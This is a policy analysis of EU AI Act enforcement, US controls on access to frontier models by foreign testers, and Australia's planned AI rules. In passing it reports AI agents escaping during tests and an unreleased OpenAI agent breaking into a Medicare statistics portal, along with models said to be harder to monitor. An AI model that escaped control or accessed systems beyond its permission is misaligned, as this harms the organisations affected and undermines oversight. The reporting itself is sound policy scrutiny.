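On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the office asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

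The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response, and asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). If those reports are right, a developer may miss some incidents, and a duty to report incidents will not help with the ones it misses.

The Commission made its most recent requests, on 2 December, under a different law. It used the Digital Services Act to ask Google, Apple and Meta about apps that create fake nude images, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

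### The date of the first requests and the duty to answer

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August cannot be right, because Virkkunen told Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers that week, and a Commission spokesman spoke to MLex about the requests the same day. Mondaq's date probably comes from a LinkedIn post about the requests that Virkkunen published on the weekend of 29 August.

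Companies had to reply to the August requests, although sources also differ on this. The requests concerned AI models and came under Article 91, under which the provider "shall supply the information requested", according to the European Commission's text. The AI Office called the document a "simple request for information", and Mondaq explains that companies may ignore a request with that name when it concerns certain AI systems rather than models. According to Euractiv, the Commission would send a second request before a company risked a fine for not responding.

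### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test

The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and the July incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to those incidents. According to a Commission official cited in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but considers that they apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market, as it says happened with Hugging Face.

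The Commission's position is strongest for a model that the developer was already selling in Europe, because the duty to assess and reduce risks covers that model anyway. It is much weaker for an internal prototype, because the company has never placed it on any market and an accidental escape is hard to describe as supplying a product.

The question of whether the Act covers some of the developers' most dangerous work can stay unsettled as long as the companies keep answering the AI Office. A fine would send that question to court, and if the Commission lost, developers would know that the Act does not cover the work. The AI Office therefore has a reason, unrelated to Washington, to gather facts before it fines anyone.

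### Staff, tools and outside experts

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official as saying that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July. Only two of them are mainly relevant here.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Regulation and compliance team | 34 |
| AI safety team | 38 |
| Additional posts the Commission has proposed | 38 |
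| Staff recommended for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 | at least 160 |

Pour Demain, a European policy organisation, made the recommendation, which Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites. Even with all the proposed posts, the two teams would have 110 people.

The AI Office probably had to start enforcement without 38 extra staff meant to monitor AI companies. AP reported on 31 July that the EU was adding them, but the Commission had only proposed the posts, and Soares explains that they depend on the EU's budget for 2027.

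The two existing teams have about two people for each of the more than 30 companies that received the training-data questions. That may be enough to check whether a company has published a form, but judging whether a developer has tested a model properly takes far more work. Fewer companies are involved in that task, and if the safety team dealt only with the five leading American developers, it would have seven or eight people for each. Britain's AISI has a much larger technical staff and does not have to defend its conclusions in court.

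Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stronger enforcement, told Soares that only about 35 people work on enforcement. She said they should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

The Commission's AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). This avoids the kind of bottleneck that Ireland became under the GDPR, but it also means that no national regulator can take up a case if the Commission hesitates.

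The Commission's technical powers are stronger than its staffing. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how the Commission evaluates models, and the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces it. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can ask to inspect and alter the system's state while testers interact with it. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would show what the testers did, so that the company cannot prepare for the tests.

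Outside experts can make up for some of the staff shortage. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, advises the AI Office. The Office can appoint panel members without a further selection process to evaluate a model, or choose other experts from a standing list. The Commission must consider whether an expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. This protects their independence but could rule out some of the most experienced people, since many evaluators of frontier models work with the companies.

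With this help, the AI Office could probably evaluate one or two models thoroughly, but it could not check most of what developers tell it about all their models. Until it evaluates a model, it relies largely on the developer's account of it.

### American threats and the Omnibus

The United States began pressing the EU over its digital laws well before these powers took effect. The commerce secretary, for example, linked tariff relief to changes in those laws. When the Commission announced in 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. He warned that it would pay "a very big price", as Soares reports.

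A fine under the AI Act could provoke Trump further. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax", so he would probably see a fine for neglecting the risk of losing control of a model as punishment for ignoring a danger that doesn't exist. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but the threats have come from Trump, who is still president.

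The Google fine is also evidence that the Commission will penalise an American company despite such threats. But the Commission had years of experience with competition cases before it imposed that fine, and Europe does not fear falling behind in search engines and app stores as it does in AI. Fining a frontier developer would be riskier for the Commission, which wants European businesses to adopt AI quickly.

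The clearest possible concession is the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes its effects:

- Delayed to 2 December 2027: duties for high-risk systems in areas such as recruitment, credit, education and policing.
- Delayed to 2 August 2028: duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.
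- Left in place: the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to fine their providers.
- Added: new bans, including the one on AI systems that create non-consensual sexual images, and stronger enforcement tools.

Some effects of the delay will be permanent. A high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties begin will be subject to them only if its design later changes significantly, although stricter terms apply to systems for public authorities. A company can therefore launch a recruitment tool in 2027 and never have to meet the duties, as long as it leaves the design largely unchanged.

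Officially, the EU delayed the rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Both problems were real, and the delay had supporters inside the EU, so it is unclear how much Washington contributed. The EU postponed rules that mainly affect companies using AI for sensitive purposes, but kept those that matter most for frontier developers.

That gives some support to the view that the EU will enforce its rules, but it is weak evidence of how the EU would behave after fining OpenAI. The rules on general-purpose models had cost American developers little by July 2026, so Washington had less reason to demand that the EU drop them than it would have after a fine.

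### Patience or fear

The European Commission had announced its approach in advance. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes dialogue as "a first tool of choice" and says that the AI Office may use its formal powers if dialogue is not sufficient.

The AI Office's later actions largely fit that description. On 17 July it discussed safety and copyright with signatories of the Code, including how to monitor models after release, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Five weeks later, it sent developers formal questions about monitoring. It sent the training-data requests to companies that had neither published the summary nor cooperated informally, and it asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions after receiving their first replies.

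Four months is also a short time in European enforcement. The Digital Markets Act has bound the largest platforms since March 2024. The Commission fined Apple and Meta under it 13 months later, in April 2025, and Google after more than two years. At that pace, the first fine under the AI Act would come between September 2027 and late 2028. The Commission has five years to impose a penalty, so the law allows it to wait.

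Critics think such a timetable is too slow for AI. Days after the Hugging Face attack became public, the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained that Europe's response "has been silence". The Commission was talking to the companies in private, so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting. By October Uuk was reporting criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources devoted to it.

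In July researchers and civil-society groups wrote to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and Virkkunen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". They argued that the credibility of the whole system depended on penalties "being used in appropriate circumstances". Touzet, whose organisation was behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years. That period ends in early February 2027.

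The second letter went in November to the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain wrote it, and two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to follow its information requests with every further step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also asked it to verify developers' claims about their computing power and test results. National leaders do not run the AI Office, so writing to them suggests that the signatories thought enforcement needed political backing as well as more staff.

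Neither letter proves that fear of Washington is holding the Commission back, and no official has said so publicly. A Commission that was simply afraid to confront American companies would probably not have sent two of them its most pointed questions of the autumn. But questions carry less risk than fines, which Trump has reacted to. The record so far therefore fits a patient regulator well, and a frightened one only slightly less well.

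An evaluation would be better evidence. It requires a developer to open its model to European testers but doesn't accuse the developer of anything, so it should provoke less retaliation than a fine. If the answers to the November questions are incomplete and the AI Office still hasn't evaluated a model by the spring, it will more likely be because the office lacks staff or is afraid to act than because it is being patient.

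### How an unused threat can work

A regulator can influence companies without fining anyone, as long as they expect a fine for breaking the rules. There is some sign of this already. Large providers were reluctant to share information in March, when the AI Office could only ask, but by the autumn they had answered its formal requests. The summer's incidents may also have made them more cooperative, so the change may not be due to the new powers alone. It also concerns information, which is the easiest thing for a developer to give.

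The earlier illustration shows how such a threat can lose its force. The developer there would follow the European rule on training as long as it put the chance of the maximum fine above about 27%. Suppose it thinks the Commission is equally likely to be resolute, fining a clear breach 80% of the time, or reluctant, fining one 10% of the time. The overall chance of a fine is then 45%, and the developer complies.

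Now a rival openly breaks the rule and the Commission does nothing. A resolute Commission would have left the breach unpunished only 20% of the time, a reluctant one 90% of the time. The developer should therefore cut its estimate that the Commission is resolute from 50% to about 18%, which lowers the estimated chance of a fine to about 23% and makes ignoring the rule the better choice. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a single unpunished breach can undo a threat that had been working well.

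Four months without a fine do much less damage than that. Nobody has established a breach, and even a determined regulator would probably not have finished a case by December. Inaction becomes dangerous when a violation is public and easy to prove. The first such case could be a failure to report a serious incident, because it is easier to show that a report is missing than that a risk assessment was inadequate. Virkkunen has said that the Commission learned of some incidents from the press, so companies may already have failed to report, although the Act's narrow definition of a serious incident may not have covered those incidents.

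A threat can also fail because it is too large to be credible, such as a threat to remove a popular model from the market over a late document. The August regulation added a smaller, more credible step. It lets the Commission order interim measures before opening formal proceedings if there is prima facie evidence of a breach and the matter is urgent. The Commission could use this power to hold back a dangerous model temporarily without first proving its whole case.

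Washington's threats have to be credible too. If Trump never imposes the "very big price" for the Google fine, European officials will have less reason to fear his next warning. If he does, both the Commission and OpenAI will know roughly what a fine on OpenAI might cost Europe.

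## Can Washington decide which foreign authorities see a model?

The US government can weaken foreign oversight by telling American developers not to share their models, without threatening anyone in Europe. In 2026 it did this with a binding order in June and, according to press reports, a request in September. It relaxed the order within three weeks, and apparently the request too. British and European officials have since tested several leading models, but the EU waited much longer than Britain, and neither can be sure its access will last.

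### Why Britain had Mythos in April and the EU did not

Anthropic shared Claude Mythos Preview in April through Project Glasswing, which lets selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports that the programme has about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google, and that AISI is the only one outside the United States.

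Anthropic's reasons for choosing AISI are not fully public, but several are plausible. AISI had tested Anthropic's models since 2024 and left sensitive details out of the results it published. Sharing a model that can break into company networks is also dangerous, so Anthropic may have preferred a body with experience of keeping one secure. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, adds that developers hesitate to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

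The EU had no legal claim to the model either, since Mythos was not on the European market. American caution about sharing a hacking tool may have contributed, but this is hard to show for April because the first formal US restrictions came two months later.

AISI's early access also gave Britain some standing with other governments. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, told reporters that many countries wanted to learn from AISI's work (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). But that standing depended on access that a company had chosen to grant.

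### The offer to ENISA

The EU responded with political pressure and private talks. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to technology commissioner Virkkunen to ask that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, get access to Mythos. Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5* reports that a parliamentary committee also invited Anthropic to a public hearing, and that the company declined because of the short notice.

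The Commission had meanwhile been talking to Anthropic for weeks. At a meeting in San Francisco in late May, the company offered to let ENISA use the model, and Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the offer on 1 June. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its own models in the same period.

The two sides still had to agree on what ENISA could do with Mythos. According to Info.sk, one sensitive question was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return. Such an exchange would be awkward for a cybersecurity agency, which might have to expose its own networks to a supplier to examine the supplier's product.

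The EU thus got an offer two months before its enforcement powers began. The size of its market and the prospect of those powers may have helped, but nobody involved has said so. The offer was easy to lose because its terms had not been agreed, and it was gone within two weeks.

### The order of 12 June

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to voluntarily submit their models for government testing 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says the period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. According to RUSI, the order puts the US government ahead of every other "trusted partner" and uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers, so a foreign government cannot check whether a given model is covered.

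Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but it has safeguards meant to keep users from its most dangerous hacking abilities. In Mythos 5, Anthropic lifts some of these safeguards for approved organisations. On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered the company to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national", including Anthropic's foreign employees.

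Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that the letter arrived at 5:21 pm on a Friday without details of the security concern. Officials told Anthropic separately that they had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method worked only in a narrow case and that people could get similar help from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It still switched off both models for everyone that night.

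Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The order may have been partly about Anthropic. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after a dispute over military contracts, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about national security. If it was mainly an attack, it is weaker evidence of a policy towards allies. But the White House intervened in a similar, milder way with OpenAI later that month, so the dispute with Anthropic cannot be the only explanation.

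On 26 June the Commerce Department eased the controls to let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a group of trusted companies and agencies, all of them American. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide the next day.

America's allies seem to have had little to do with this. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in Évian while the order was in force, but they did not discuss it, according to RUSI. News did emerge at the summit that the White House and Anthropic were working on a way to judge how serious a model's flaws are. The controls ended after weeks of negotiation between the government and Anthropic, which suggests that the company had more influence on the outcome than Britain or the EU.

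Foreign institutions' access to Mythos stayed uncertain after the controls ended, and ENISA waited until September. Chatham House had assumed in early July that the EU would regain its access.

### The law behind the order

The June order was the first known time the United States applied export controls to a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Export law can apply to a foreign national using a model in California because it treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as a "deemed export". The same rule can cover indirect use, for example when a company's internal software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to the model.

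The Commerce Department used a private letter instead of a public regulation. The law journal Just Security explains that these "is-informed" letters tell a company it needs a licence for certain exports, and that the department has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. A letter takes effect without public notice, so allied governments had no chance to object before the models became unavailable.

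Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department tell a person that specific exports need a licence.

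An essay published by the Harvard Law Review finds the second ground odd. That section concerns military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

The objection looks strong against an order that cut off AISI along with everyone else, since Britain is hardly comparable to Russia for this purpose. But the first ground is broader and might support a similar order without the second. The controls lasted only 18 days, which left little time for a court to decide. A company also has to obey such an order while contesting it, so even an order later found unlawful could keep a model from foreign testers past its release date.

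### Approval for partner lists

In late June the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, citing a single unnamed source. Axios calls it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI first released the model to a small group of trusted partners.

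In July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI would need the government to approve the lists of organisations that could use their restricted models. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, a White House official disputed this, saying the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily.

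The official's description may be legally accurate, but a company that had lost two models overnight in June had good reason to treat a request as more than a suggestion. It also had no published text to hold the government to. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed a model-testing framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to release the details.

None of this immediately stopped British testing. AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, and the runs it disclosed in August included Mythos 5, although it is unclear when AISI first received that model.

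### September: an older model for the EU and none for Britain

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received it first, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, later confirmed this on the record. He told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

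The Financial Times called this the first time that AISI had not received a major model before launch. That is a slight overstatement, since Google gave AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in 2025. ITPro's narrower claim, that this was the first time with an Anthropic model, is easier to defend.

Nobody has publicly established why Anthropic held Mythos 5.1 back. British officials feared that American companies were falling into line with the Trump administration, according to TNW. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, called the decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that AISI has more capacity than its American counterpart. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, instead blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. Washington may have asked Anthropic not to share the model abroad, or the company may have decided after June that doing so was not worth the risk. In the second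 case, the June order would have affected Anthropic's behaviour two months after the order ended.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) describes months of wrangling over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions had made harder. ENISA would not get Mythos 5.1, so European officials began testing a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

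OpenAI moved much faster, giving ENISA GPT-6 Astra about a week after the model's launch on 3 September. The Commission did not say whether political pressure had produced either result. Its new powers may have encouraged both companies to cooperate, but Anthropic had made its offer before those powers existed, and OpenAI may have wanted to look better than Anthropic, which had kept the EU waiting.

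ENISA's tests probably rest on Anthropic's cooperation rather than on the AI Act, though Clubic presents them as one of the Act's first practical uses. Clubic cites Article 55, which sets out what developers must do, but the Commission's right to evaluate a model comes from Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" and mentioned no legal demand. ENISA is also a different body from the AI Office. Its tests can help Europe defend its networks, but they are not a formal check of whether Anthropic obeys the law.

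Two weeks later, on 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain's AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* attributes Politico's report to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. ITPro adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and links it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which had launched two days earlier.

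A British official, also anonymous, confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that OpenAI declined to comment and that the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the United States and the companies. Burnham had spent that week at the United Nations promoting AISI as a leader in AI safety, while Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

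The senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release only three weeks earlier. Both statements could be true if American agencies had finished with Astra first. Otherwise, the policy was newer or less consistent than the official claimed.

### The October reversal and the models since then

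On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn its request. Reuters reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond. The next day, Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

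Narayan said that Britain had worked with the US government to "retain" its access, and The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss. He named only one of the models that AISI was testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of Google's model does not by itself prove that the request had ended.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access may be too low. They probably counted from the Politico report to the Telegraph report, since they cite both and the two are 17 days apart. But the White House must have made its request before Politico learned of it.

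Better evidence came in December. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and that the release came about two weeks before AISI published the result on 1 December. At least one American developer has therefore shared a new frontier model with Britain before launch since the October announcement. It is less clear whether Anthropic has done the same. AISI plans to run the same cyberattack exercise on other companies' models, The Jakarta Post reports, but has not said which ones.

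Britain's own secrecy makes this hard to check. In January a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI early access to their latest models. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records Narayan's reply that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. A developer or an American official could therefore delay AISI's access to a model without the public finding out, unless someone told a journalist.

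The evidence for the main events is uneven:

| Event | On the record | Unconfirmed or unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| June export controls | The Commerce Department imposed them on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June | Which military-intelligence uses the department feared |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 | OpenAI began with a small group of partners | One unnamed source says two White House offices asked for this |
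| Mythos 5.1 | AISI's director says no organisation outside the US had it | Whether Washington or Anthropic made the decision |
| September request | No government or company has confirmed it publicly | Unnamed American and British officials describe it |
| October reversal | Narayan says AISI can test the latest models | The Telegraph reports that Washington changed its mind; the terms are unknown |

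### How much control Washington has

These events could mean that Washington has a veto over voluntary testing abroad. In June it cut off every foreign tester by law. In September a request was apparently enough, although neither company had a legal duty to comply with it. McBride expects more of this. The objection is that Washington has used its power inconsistently, because AISI kept receiving some models throughout the summer and both restrictions ended quickly.

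Another reading is that Washington only wanted to see the models first. Politico described a delay until an American review ended, and the executive order of 2 June had already given the US government first access. This reading explains the September request fairly well, but not the June order, which applied to a model the public was already using, or the case of Mythos 5.1, which ENISA still could not access nine days after its release.

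If AISI has to wait for American agencies to finish with a model, the delay can limit its influence over the release as much as a refusal would. If a developer submits a model 30 days before release and the American agencies spend 20 days on it, AISI has ten days left. If they take all 30, AISI gets the model on launch day, when the developer has much less opportunity to fix what the testers find.

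The October reversal gives some support to a third reading, that allies can negotiate. The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while NDTV Profit reported that Narayan credited a summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. Britain could also offer AISI's help with tests that its smaller American counterpart may not have the staff to run. Chatham House had argued in July that shutting out foreign institutes weakens the evidence that everyone, including the United States, needs in a crisis.

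It is unclear what Britain gave in return, if anything. On the day of Narayan's announcement, AISI published a plan to improve technical practice in the industry. AISI named its American counterpart as a partner and said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" (AI Security Institute, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, 2026). American officials may have found that reassuring, but AISI has always relied on voluntary cooperation, so the statement is weak evidence of a concession.

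The year's events as a whole best fit the reading that Washington has a veto, which a friendly government can sometimes persuade it not to use. Narayan said he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but he based that on conversations. No published agreement would stop this administration or a later one from making the same request again.

### Whether the EU's right to evaluate would survive a conflict

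Article 92 of the AI Act gives the EU a legal right to examine models, which Britain lacks. Nobody has yet tested what would happen if American law forbade a developer to comply.

A request like the one in September would create no legal conflict, so a developer could not easily tell the Commission that it must break European law because the White House asked it to. It would have to choose between risking a fine and displeasing its own government. The AI Act would therefore give Europe a real advantage. The company would have no legal excuse unless Washington issued a formal order, though Washington can do that with a single letter, as it did in June.

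An order as broad as the June one would make the Commission's right almost useless for a different reason. A developer that cannot provide a model to any foreign national cannot sell it in Europe, so Washington would already have carried out the Commission's strongest threat, which is to take the model off the European market.

The difficult case is a narrower order that lets Europeans use a filtered model but forbids the company to show foreign governments the unfiltered one. If Anthropic sold Fable 5 across the EU, for example, the AI Office might want to test the underlying model with its safeguards off. That would be close to asking for Mythos 5, which Washington might well want to keep from foreign officials even while Fable remained on sale.

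The developer would then break the law in one place or the other. It would probably obey Washington, which can prosecute its executives and reach most of its staff and computers. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe, but in June Anthropic complied first and negotiated afterwards. The Commission could fine the company, though it would have to show intent or negligence, and the company would argue that it had no lawful choice. The Commission could also withdraw the model from the European market, but that would hurt European customers because of a decision made in Washington.

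The Commission might avoid the problem by using its power to appoint independent experts. It could ask American citizens to run the tests in the United States and report only the results, though these might also be sensitive if they described how to make the model attack a network. Alternatively, the Commerce Department could license the disclosure, since its June letter relied on powers to require export licences, but the EU would then need American permission to use a right that its own law already gives it.

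Timing reduces the risk of a clash. Article 92 applies to models on the European market, so the Commission would normally ask for access after release, when a 30-day American review should already have ended. The EU's legal right therefore does not replace the access Britain gets by agreement, which lets AISI find a fault while the developer still has time to fix it before launch. The AI Act gives the Commission no comparable right to see a model that early.

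## What other countries have obtained, alone and together

Most countries have neither a market as large as the EU's nor a testing institute with AISI's standing. A few have still acted alone. For example, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and South Korea made large foreign developers name a local representative. The best-documented case is Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government website in June 2026. OpenAI apologized to the Australian government and promised faster warnings, and the government plans to introduce binding rules in 2027. Countries have obtained less by acting together than by acting alone.

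### The breach of the Medicare portal

On 18 June, an unreleased OpenAI model looking for information on public health spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened files that were not public. OpenAI found out in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September in an email to a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). When Australia's deputy prime minister met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week earlier, the company had not yet formally reported the breach.

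The direct harm was small, since the files held general statistics and there is no evidence that the agent reached anyone's medical records. But Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might not have found out about the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He apologised and called the company's response "not good enough".

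Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately, even if it did not yet understand what had happened. It was also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches. It now monitored models in real time during training, and an alarm went off if a model used the internet in an unintended way. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this had already let the company warn the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. OpenAI had waited at least ten days after learning of the Medicare breach.

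OpenAI did not describe these changes as limited to Australia, so they may be among the few cases in which a foreign government affected how a developer supervises training. Australia probably had more influence on the promise of prompt notice than on the closer monitoring of training. Kwon said the company had learned the need for prompt notice from this case, whereas the Hugging Face attack would have given OpenAI a reason to monitor training more closely anyway. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about agents that had acted against their users' intentions.

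OpenAI is not expected to face a penalty. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, and that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer a reporter who asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges for that reason.

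### The rules Australia plans

On 10 November Albanese announced safety and security standards for all frontier developers operating in Australia, and a regulator to enforce them. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) lists six duties under consideration. Developers would have to secure their models throughout development and use, manage serious risks, report incidents quickly, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and adapt to updated standards. Most of these resemble duties in the EU's Code of Practice.

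The Australian rules could nevertheless cover more than the European ones. The EU's duties begin when a company places a model on the market, while Albanese described duties for companies that operate in Australia. If the law keeps that approach, it could cover an unreleased model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. The law could also cover milder incidents, since a government review recommended that ministers consider requiring reports of "misaligned behaviour". The EU's definition of a serious incident requires grave harm or a breach of fundamental rights law.

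Some press reports made these measures sound more settled than they were.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Immediate notice of breaches | OpenAI has promised it, but no AI law requires it |
| Incident reports, independent evaluation and published frameworks | The government has announced them and plans a bill for 2027 |
| A crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model | The government is considering options |
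| Evaluators working inside AI companies | A parliamentary committee has recommended them |
| Early access for security agencies to models trained in Australia | The same committee has recommended it |

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. They also conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to report. Their support is a small concession, since OpenAI has already promised to do what the law would require.

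A reporting duty would be hard to enforce, because the regulator might never learn of an incident that a company did not disclose. The committee proposed two remedies in its final report, which the law firm Piper Alderman summarises in *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). First, regulators could not use the information in a mandatory report to penalise the company that submitted it, although they could still investigate independently. Second, evaluators would have "employee-like access" to a developer's systems, so they might see incidents that the company had missed or did not want to report.

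If Australia made early access to AI models a condition of training them there, the government would have some leverage over companies that want to build in the country. These companies also want looser copyright rules, which the government has refused to grant. But a developer can avoid the condition by training its models elsewhere, and Australia's economy is only about a tenth the size of the EU's.

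American opposition may not stop the bill. Australia's parliament passed an online safety law on 25 November even though the American ambassador had complained that it would burden American companies more than their competitors, WPXI's *Australia passes online safety law* reports. The law covers AI chatbots and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. But it concerns harmful material and conduct online, so it does not show how Australia would deal with an agent that escapes from a test.

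### The network of safety institutes

The Australian committee suggested that developers training their models abroad could meet its requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes. This would give the network a legal role it does not have now. Several governments set it up in 2024 to share information and improve testing methods. Its members include Britain, the EU, Japan, Kenya and, nominally, the United States. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes it as loose and "not designed for political action".

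The network's joint tests have mainly helped the institutes compare their methods. The first, in November 2024, examined how well Meta's Llama 3.1 answered general knowledge questions, kept to the facts in a given text and worked in several languages. Meta had already published the model's weights, so the institutes could test it without the company's permission, and the test is no evidence that the network can get access to an unreleased model. Later tests covered safeguards in ten languages, and then whether AI agents would leak sensitive information or help with fraud and hacking.

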